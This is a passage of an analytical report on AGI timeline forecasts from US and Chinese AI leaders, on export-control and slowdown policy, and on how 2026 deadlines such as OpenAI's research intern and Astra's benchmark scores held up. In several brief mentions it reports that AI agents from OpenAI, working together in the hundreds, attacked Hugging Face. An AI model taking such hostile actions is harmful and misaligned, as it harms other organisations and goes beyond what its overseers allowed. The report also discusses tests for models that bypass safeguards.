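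Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that China's access to millions of chips would decide whether the world became "bipolar" or stayed "unipolar", with the United States alone in the lead, according to Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek’s Advances “Expected”*.

The case for export controls depends heavily on when AGI arrives. The controls deny China foreign chips, but they also give it a reason to build its own. If powerful AI arrives before Chinese chipmakers catch up, the controls will have worked when they were most needed. Otherwise, the United States may have helped to create a rival industry. On Liang's forecast of when the shortage of Chinese chips will end, the controls would still be holding China back if AGI arrived when Hassabis now expects it, but perhaps not if it arrived in 2035.

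Anthropic kept making the argument after the forecast dates had changed. In *2028*, published in May 2026, the company expected transformative AI to arrive by 2028 and proposed tighter controls that might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It described the current lead as "at least several months". It cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

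### What Anthropic asked the White House for

In March 2025 Anthropic answered a White House request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. In the formal submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the summary on its website, the company gave a firmer and narrower forecast, saying that it expected such systems "in late 2026 or early 2027". But on the submission's opening page, Anthropic also stated without any hedge that powerful AI will be built during Trump's administration, which ends in January 2029.

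The measures Anthropic requested depend on the date to different degrees.

| Area | What Anthropic asked for | How much the case depends on a near date |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Keep the AI Safety Institute and develop national-security tests for powerful models | Little, since the models of 2025 already gave cause for concern |
| Chips | Control the H20, a chip Nvidia sold to China; review more small orders; fund enforcement | Heavily, because China may later make enough chips itself |
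| Security | Share intelligence with AI companies and speed up security clearances | Partly, since models are already worth stealing |
| Electricity | Build 50 gigawatts of additional power for AI by 2027 | Almost entirely |
| Government use | Use AI wherever federal staff process text, images, audio or video | Little |
| Economy | Add questions about AI to official surveys | Little |

The electricity target was 50 gigawatts in less than three years, while Wu's target for Alibaba is more than 20 gigawatts by 2032. Anthropic projected that training one leading model would need about five gigawatts by 2027. A government that expected AGI in 2040 would have had little reason to build so much so quickly, though ordinary demand for AI might have justified some of it. Anthropic also stood to gain from cheaper power, federal contracts and limits on Chinese rivals.

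When the administration published its plan in July 2025, Anthropic said many of the recommendations reflected its submission, including those on data-centre permits, federal use of AI and safety testing. Anthropic still wanted strict export controls and rules on transparency. The overlap is weak evidence that the forecast persuaded anyone, because officials received thousands of responses and other companies also wanted permits and contracts.

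The administration was much less receptive on chips, where the date mattered more. It restricted the H20 in April 2025 but reversed this that summer. Around the turn of the year, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200, with the American government taking 25% of the proceeds. At Davos, Amodei called this a "major mistake" (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision*, 2026). Officials who believed that China could use such chips to build powerful AI within a year or two would hardly have approved the sales. Some may have accepted the date but thought it more important to keep China dependent on American technology. The November 2026 rules on renting chips abroad moved policy back towards what Anthropic wanted.

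### Asking for more time

Amodei had been asking governments to act before powerful AI arrived, but in September 2026 he also wanted companies to delay its arrival. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had started to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. His nearest deadline, six to 12 months, was in a warning about a swarm of agents, a danger short of AGI.

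Amodei believed that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to make the models safer. He thought proposals for a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The value of a delay therefore depends on when it comes, and he thought models were now capable enough for researchers to learn from them.

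He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first of these. He wanted companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime because "passing laws can take time" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*) and a law might come too late.

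The size of the American lead limits how long a slowdown can last. If American companies are eight months ahead and delay their models by a year while Chinese companies carry on as before, the Chinese companies would end up four months ahead. With an 18-month lead, the Americans would still be six months ahead. This explains why Amodei asks for both a slowdown and tighter export controls, since the controls are supposed to create the lead that a slowdown would use up. The calculation probably exaggerates the loss, because Anthropic says that Chinese companies stay close partly by training on the outputs of American models, and they would have less to copy if American progress slowed.

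Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that a slowdown of a year or two would not be enough. He thinks making the risk from superintelligence very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. He and Dario Amodei disagree mainly about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, and a better forecast of when it will arrive would not settle that.

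Lifland was responding to Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. In it, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a limit could apply whenever AI reached a given stage, so Congress would not need to agree on a year. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei had asserted, without really arguing, that careful companies could make AI's risks very small.

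### Hassabis's provocative terms

Hassabis closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity" and, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), that society had only a few years left to prepare for AGI. He told Axios afterwards that he had used "a little bit provocative" terms partly to make governments, economists and the public prepare more urgently.

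He was talking about his choice of words, and did not say that he had moved a date closer for effect. His estimate in the same interview, 2030 or possibly 2029, was more careful than the slogan. He told Semafor that his team had debated the closing line and that he wanted to be "authentic" about what he thought. He may well have believed what he said and still chosen the most alarming way to say it. His numerical estimates are a better guide to when he expects AGI than his talk of a singularity.

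In July Hassabis reused the phrase in a proposal for an American standards body, funded largely by industry and overseen by the federal government. Companies would let the body examine their most capable models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. Evaluators would test for cyber and biological threats and for attempts by models to bypass their safeguards, and would update the tests every quarter.

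Yet in the interview in which he put AGI two to three years away, Hassabis opposed regulating things that researchers do not fully understand. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reports that he thought this would almost certainly produce bad regulation, which would do more harm than none. If AGI is near, governments have a reason to hurry but less time to learn what to regulate. His standards body might help, because voluntary tests would produce knowledge before anyone wrote binding rules.

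### Replies from officials and critics

Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei's September essay, and Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI on the same terms, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express.

Trump called the companies' concerns "a hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He also said that "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He therefore agrees with Amodei that leadership in AI could be decisive, but concludes that the United States should not slow down. A nearer date for AGI would also strengthen his case for speed.

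David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. He added that AI companies could slow down without anyone's permission and would face large liability claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, dismissed the risks as overblown.

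Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took the essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's public offering. He also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier. If they do, a general slowdown would help them keep their positions. Sacks's accusation is therefore plausible, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. Huang also has an interest, because a slowdown or tighter controls would affect his chip sales.

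In testimony to a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) said that Anthropic had cut off companies anywhere in the world with majority Chinese ownership. He described chips and the tools to make them as the most important controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. Giving up these customers cost Anthropic money, which suggests that it believes its argument about China, but this is weaker evidence that it believes AGI will arrive in a particular year.

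Trump's resistance later eased in part. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence, which the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. The Hugging Face attack is at least as likely as the forecasts to explain Trump's shift, since he had heard near dates for AGI well before the attack. Congress remained divided and did not pass the binding federal testing law that Amodei had asked for in June.

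### The Chinese government's calendar

The Chinese government sets target years for AI in its plans. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in 2017. In August 2025 it issued guidelines for "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI across the economy and public services.

| Document | Year | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries |
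| 2017 plan | 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, and world-leading work in some areas |
| 2017 plan | 2030 | Become the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth over 1 trillion yuan |
| AI Plus | 2027 | More than 70% adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar products |
| AI Plus | 2030 | More than 90% adoption |
| AI Plus | 2035 | Enter a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" |

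China could meet all these goals without AGI. Its companies could lead the world in 2030 with systems that still fell short of human ability, and 90% of users could have agents that only booked trains and filled in forms. Most of the goals are targets for output or use. They can be only partly checked, because officials have some freedom to decide what counts as adoption or as the world's main centre.

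In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee published recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The recommendations call for breakthroughs in AI theory and core technology, full implementation of AI Plus, and Chinese leadership in industrial applications of AI. They list embodied intelligence among the industries of the future, alongside nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces, but do not mention AGI. The plan that the legislature took up the following March is longer and may mention AGI in its details.

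In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and a month later the city of Beijing issued measures to promote it. The term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI of the kind behind ChatGPT, which had been released five months before the Politburo's call.

### The dispute over whether Beijing is racing

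In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States race to AGI with a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes the Chinese Communist Party as highly motivated to lead in AI. It says that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. China's state AI fund also invested in DeepSeek, whose founder says AGI is his goal.

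These facts are good evidence that Beijing wants to lead in AI and is willing to let companies pursue AGI, but weaker evidence that it is trying to reach AGI first by a particular year. Even Anthropic, which has an interest in tighter controls, acknowledges that AI Plus gives high priority to using AI across the economy and government.

Sceptics point to that emphasis, and to the lack of urgency about AGI that Chan found in China. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for AI development to be oriented towards applications, though he also wanted the country to mobilise its resources and become self-reliant. That September, the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for them. If Beijing expected AGI to decide the balance of power within three years, it would probably have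 let its companies buy every chip they could get. Turning chips away makes more sense if it expects the contest to last long enough for Chinese factories to catch up.

American fears also developed before there was much evidence that China was racing to build AGI. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, general concern about the misuse of advanced AI became concern in 2021 and 2022 about what China might do if it reached AGI first. The advantages China would gain remained "unspecified", but the concern contributed to the export controls of October 2022.

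Chinese statements in 2026 do not settle whether China is hurrying towards AGI, because a government may object to being held back either way. After Amodei's September essay, China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown*. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper that Alberto quotes, saw an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

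China has concentrated on international governance. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. At the September 2026 BRICS summit, Xi called for open-source development and a global pact on AI governance, according to Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA*.

Later that month, China and the United States agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The plainer name fits Beijing's preference not to build policy around superintelligence, but Beijing said it valued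 Washington's use of the term, Reuters reported.

Amodei's argument depends less on Beijing's intentions than Lifland's proposal does. Even if the Chinese government has no deadline for AGI, Chinese companies can follow American ones closely, and a slowdown would let them catch up. Under Lifland's proposal, a government that is not trying to reach AGI first would give up less by agreeing to wait.

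### Whether official dates discourage private ones

Chinese company leaders may avoid giving dates for AGI because they don't want to publicly contradict the State Council, which has already published its own timetable for AI, though this is an inference. A founder who predicted AGI by 2028 would imply that the council's adoption target for 2030 was too modest, or that its plan for 2035 would be outdated.

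But none of the targets in the table is a date for AGI, so a founder's forecast would not directly contradict any of them. Robin Li's "more than ten years" and the DeepSeek researcher's 10 to 20 years did not follow the official milestones. Wu chose 2032 for his data centres, a year that appears in neither document. Liang did not name a year in private either.

More likely, the Chinese government's timetable gives company leaders less reason to predict when AGI will arrive. Amodei published his forecasts partly to persuade the US government, which had no timetable of its own for powerful AI. Chinese officials have already decided to promote AI and have set targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. A company that wants their support can show how its products help meet those targets, and a forecast of AGI would add little to that case.

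## What happened when the dates came due

Amodei's forecasts gave American officials a reason to hurry. Some of the deadlines he and Altman set have now passed, and in most cases the company that set the deadline also judged whether it had met it.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's goal was to have an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal "according to our measurements". By its definition, an intern can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

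The September definition leaves out two things OpenAI's leaders had described in October 2025. Altman had said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and OpenAI had promised in its roadmap that the intern would significantly speed up scientists' work. OpenAI did report that many of its staff think agents are speeding up research, but it warned that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its figures.

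Most of those figures measure how much the staff use agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every working day of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this research output, but OpenAI was counting running time, so an agent that spends a day on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully describes the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

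OpenAI also tried to measure how often agents succeeded. It had an AI system judge whether they had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. The definition mentions longer tasks, of a few days, and OpenAI found that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

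The interventions are consistent with OpenAI having met its goal, since an intern by definition works under direction. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. That is true, although OpenAI also published the number that critics found most useful. OpenAI probably met its own definition on time, but nobody outside the company can confirm this. Gear Live suggests watching whether better models start to arrive faster, which outsiders can see.

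### Amodei's 90% of code

On 10 March 2025 Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within 12 months. The first forecast fell due between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

He didn't specify whose code he meant. If he meant all code written anywhere, the forecast failed by a wide margin. The most favourable reading is that he meant his own company's code. *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, eight months after the later end of his range. The company would presumably have written "over 90%" if it could, so the forecast probably failed on this reading too. A share of just over 80% would leave people almost twice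 as much code to write as 90% would.

Amodei judged the forecast more kindly, telling Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview that it had come true at Anthropic and some other places. He may have been counting every line Claude wrote, including those engineers later threw away, whereas Anthropic's published figure counts only merged code. He also called the share of lines a weak measure, since a company whose AI writes 90% of its code may still need its engineers to decide what to build.

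Amodei's forecast was wrong about the date but correctly predicted the direction of change. Anthropic says Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025. Someone who heard Amodei in March and expected the share to reach only 20% by the following spring would have been much further off than he was, at least about Anthropic.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

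OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. A few years earlier, those scores would have sounded like proof of AGI. Brockman thought that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to Astra itself, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

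ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system in an unfamiliar game on a 64-by-64 grid without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities the test measures: exploring, building a model of how the game works, working out the goal, and planning how to reach it. Such games suit this purpose because a model can't have memorised the answers.

Astra's score depended on the harness, the software that presents the game to the model and passes back its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with an OpenAI-specific adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

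There are arguments for both figures, since a standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies but can hold back a model that works differently from the others. In an earlier disagreement with OpenAI, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the test but accepted general settings that any customer could use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now intends to publish both results side by side.

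The foundation would not call Astra AGI on either score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Mike Knoop, its other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Greg Kamradt, also of the foundation, whom OpenAI quoted in its launch post, said that Astra effectively matched people on this benchmark. It had used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The two statements are compatible, because a system can match people at learning new games and still be unable to do most of the jobs people do.

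Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that OpenAI left GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work, out of both the launch announcement and the accompanying safety document. GDPval uses tasks from 44 occupations, so it comes closer to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter than a game or a mathematics problem does. A high score would not have proved that OpenAI had reached AGI, because GDPval tests single tasks and a job consists of many connected ones over months. Still, when OpenAI welcomed people to the AGI era, it could have been expected to show how its model does on the work in its own definition.

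The Next Web reports that a Fortune journalist compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch announcement and found that five numbers had changed after publication. Astra's stated hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. These changes don't affect the argument about AGI, but they are a reason to wait for outside tests before treating a launch-day score as evidence.

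A week before the launch, Jensen Huang of Nvidia went further than ARC Prize and told investors that AGI had already arrived for many tasks, according to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026). But success at many tasks is not general intelligence, and by that standard AGI could have been announced at almost any time since computers began to beat people at arithmetic.

### Altman's deadline of 31 December

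Altman had still not announced an internal AGI at the start of December 2026. On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, OpenAI published an essay under his and Brockman's names. The essay proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and The Free Press Journal's summary of it, *ChatGPT Turns 4*, includes no claim that OpenAI has built AGI. Business Standard reported that Altman, speaking at re:Invent on 1 December, described OpenAI's next class of models as still to come.

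Even if he announces nothing by the end of the month, his forecast will be hard to disprove, because he predicted only an internal system that he himself would call AGI. Brockman already believes the company has reached AGI, so at least one senior colleague could sincerely support a claim of success.

A later release would allow a partial check. If OpenAI releases a model in 2027 that it had finished in 2026, customers can test whether it does most office work better than the people now paid for it. If it doesn't, Altman could not have been using the charter's definition. He could still reply that he had meant the ability to invent things, so only an admission from him would settle the matter.

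Altman has admitted before that OpenAI missed a date for AGI. The company's earlier date was 2025, and in August 2026 he told TIME that the company was "not quite yet" there. In January 2025, OpenAI employees' posts about new models led some fans to believe that the company had already built AGI. Altman told the fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold, according to Fortune (2025), but that same month he wrote that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

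One of his more modest forecasts has held up well. In June 2025 he predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems that could find novel insights. OpenAI says Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians outside the company can check a proof, so this is the easiest of his forecasts to verify.

The November essay also suggests a measure that could replace arguments about AGI. OpenAI wants to base safety thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and has promised to publish its progress. A model that gives each correct next token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of four, and better models have lower perplexity. A forecast such as "a perplexity below three on this set of documents by December 2027" would be much easier to judge than a forecast of AGI, provided that outsiders could run the same documents through the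 model. However, readers would learn less from it about what the model could do at work.

### Powerful AI, element by element

Amodei's date of "as early as 2026" is easier to check because his 2024 essay lists the properties of powerful AI. The table compares these properties with what AI companies had shown by early December 2026. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, but it still counts because Amodei did not say that Anthropic would build powerful AI first.

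| What Amodei's definition requires | Evidence in 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| More capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Very high scores in mathematics and help with open problems; nothing comparable for most other fields | Perhaps in mathematics |
| Can use a computer as a remote worker does | Astra works with browsers and ordinary software | Largely |
| Can work alone for hours, days or weeks | Over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help | No |
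| Can direct laboratory equipment and robots through a computer | Models increasingly direct robots in warehouses, factories and laboratories, by Pachocki's account | Partly |
| Can run in millions of copies, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | A job search in 2 minutes 51 seconds that would take a person five hours; number of copies unknown | Speed, on some tasks |
| Copies can work together | 16 agents shared out a mathematics problem; hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face | Yes |

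In OpenAI's job search example, the work was done at about 105 times human speed. Agents therefore became fast and cooperative before they could work independently, and the ones that cooperated best were attacking another company. Agents still need human help in AI research, where OpenAI has every reason to make them work. This is harder to explain away than a lack of breadth, which could be because companies hadn't tested their models in enough fields.

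Powerful AI had probably not arrived by early December, but this doesn't refute Amodei's essay, because 2026 was only the earliest date he gave. Anthropic told the White House it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and that forecast is at greater risk of being proved wrong.

### What outside forecasters expect

People with less at stake give later dates, partly because they are forecasting something different. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports on an expert panel surveyed in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

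The condition makes the forecast later than "2050" suggests. If a typical expert gives AGI an 80% chance this century and expects half of that to fall by 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches one half only after that. Amodei's figure was about one half by early 2029. But the institute asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is a very high bar, because one occupation that AI was slow to master would be enough to delay AGI by decades.

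In late July 2026, users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, expected "weakly general AI", a system that passes a short list of tests, in August 2028. They expected the "first general AI system", which must also be able to assemble a complicated model car, in October 2032. The first date is at the start of Hassabis's latest range, and the second is more than three years after its end. Hassabis therefore agrees with the Metaculus users only if he means something close to the weaker threshold, which doesn't fit his usual definition.

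Outsiders can also be wrong in the other direction. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. The same experts could underestimate test scores and still be right about AGI, if good scores don't carry over to ordinary work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* treats the nature of this gap between clean and messy tasks as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure it so far are rather odd, and include a simulated vending-machine business and a real café where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

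### What can be scored on the Chinese side

Liang's order of steps has had one early test. He argues that agents will reach a limit because they can't keep what they learn. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 partly support him, since the model did far better when its reasoning carried over from one step to the next. Nvidia had a similar result in August, when it gave Claude Opus 5 a lasting memory and a supervising program that intervened when the model was repeating itself without making progress. The system cleared every public demonstration game, although Chollet pointed out that this was not the same as scoring 100% on the benchmark itself.

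Neither company changed the model's parameters to get these gains. If software that preserves a model's working notes is enough, agents may get past Liang's limit without continual learning in his sense, which would fit better with Yang's emphasis on long context. The evidence is slight, because remembering a game for an hour is a much smaller task than learning how a company works over two months. If OpenAI built its automated researcher by March 2028 with a model that still couldn't learn on the job, that would be stronger evidence and would mean Liang had the order wrong.

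Liang also told investors that he wanted to cut the gap with the leading American models to six months, or even three, but he set no deadline for doing so. One can measure this gap by taking a new DeepSeek model's score on a test and counting back to the date when an American model first reached it. The result depends on the test, and a company can choose the one that makes its gap look smallest. Liang's related estimate, that China could match foreign models in one to two years, runs until May 2028, and only the hopeful part, "perhaps even in 2026", was about to expire in December.

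Wu's target for 2032 is the furthest away, but progress towards it can be checked halfway, which isn't possible for AGI. To get from today's 4 to 6 gigawatts to 20 in six years, Alibaba must expand by 22% to 31% a year. At a steady rate, it would have about 9 to 11 gigawatts by the end of 2029. If it has only seven by then, the target will be at risk.

### What a wrong date costs

So far, missed dates have cost American leaders very little money. Anthropic sold shares at an enormous valuation more than a year after Amodei's forecast about code came due, and investors offered OpenAI capital after AGI failed to arrive in 2025. 新智元 argues that Altman can't miss again, because he has to show AGI before OpenAI goes public in 2027, when it will compete for investors with a rival that is already listed. That may be so, but revenue has impressed investors more than forecasts have, and those who doubt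 OpenAI's claims about AGI can still judge the company by its sales.

Forecasters measure their errors with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as one if the event happened and zero if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Amodei's even odds of powerful AI by early 2029 will score 0.25 whatever happens. His 90% for 2036 will score 0.01 if he is right and 0.81 if he is wrong, so the outcome affects his score only for the later date. Altman's August forecast can't be scored because he gave no probability.

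A wrong date may do the most harm to people who acted on it. If powerful AI comes in 2040, a government that built power stations for 2027 will have paid for them too early, and its officials may ignore the next warning. If it comes sooner than a leader predicted, people who trusted the later date will have less time to prepare than they expected. Robin Li's prediction of "more than ten years" could cause this second kind of harm, though it would not be seen as a missed deadline.

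OpenAI's date for an automated researcher carries a different risk. Meeting it could be worse than missing it, because OpenAI, by its own admission, does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Pachocki expects voluntary slowdowns and hopes they become common, but his employer still aims for March 2028. If OpenAI misses that date, it will be able to say that it slowed down for safety.

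OpenAI's own figures are a reason for some caution about that excuse. In the week after it restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training it analysed, but researchers offset about 85% of that decline by moving computing power to other models. Restricting one model therefore need not delay the whole programme by much. The September pause was broader, covering training and evaluation of the most capable models, and OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

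A mistake by Liang would do most of its damage inside DeepSeek. If continual learning turns out to be unnecessary, he will have given his researchers' free time to the wrong problem, and a rival that worked on longer contexts or on robots may be ahead. Few outsiders would call this a failed prediction, and his investors would have no missed date to complain about. A miss by Wu would be easier to see, because shareholders can compare the data centres he builds with his target. But he can revise the target openly and blame American chip rules, as he began to do within two months, and Alibaba would still own whatever data centres it had built.
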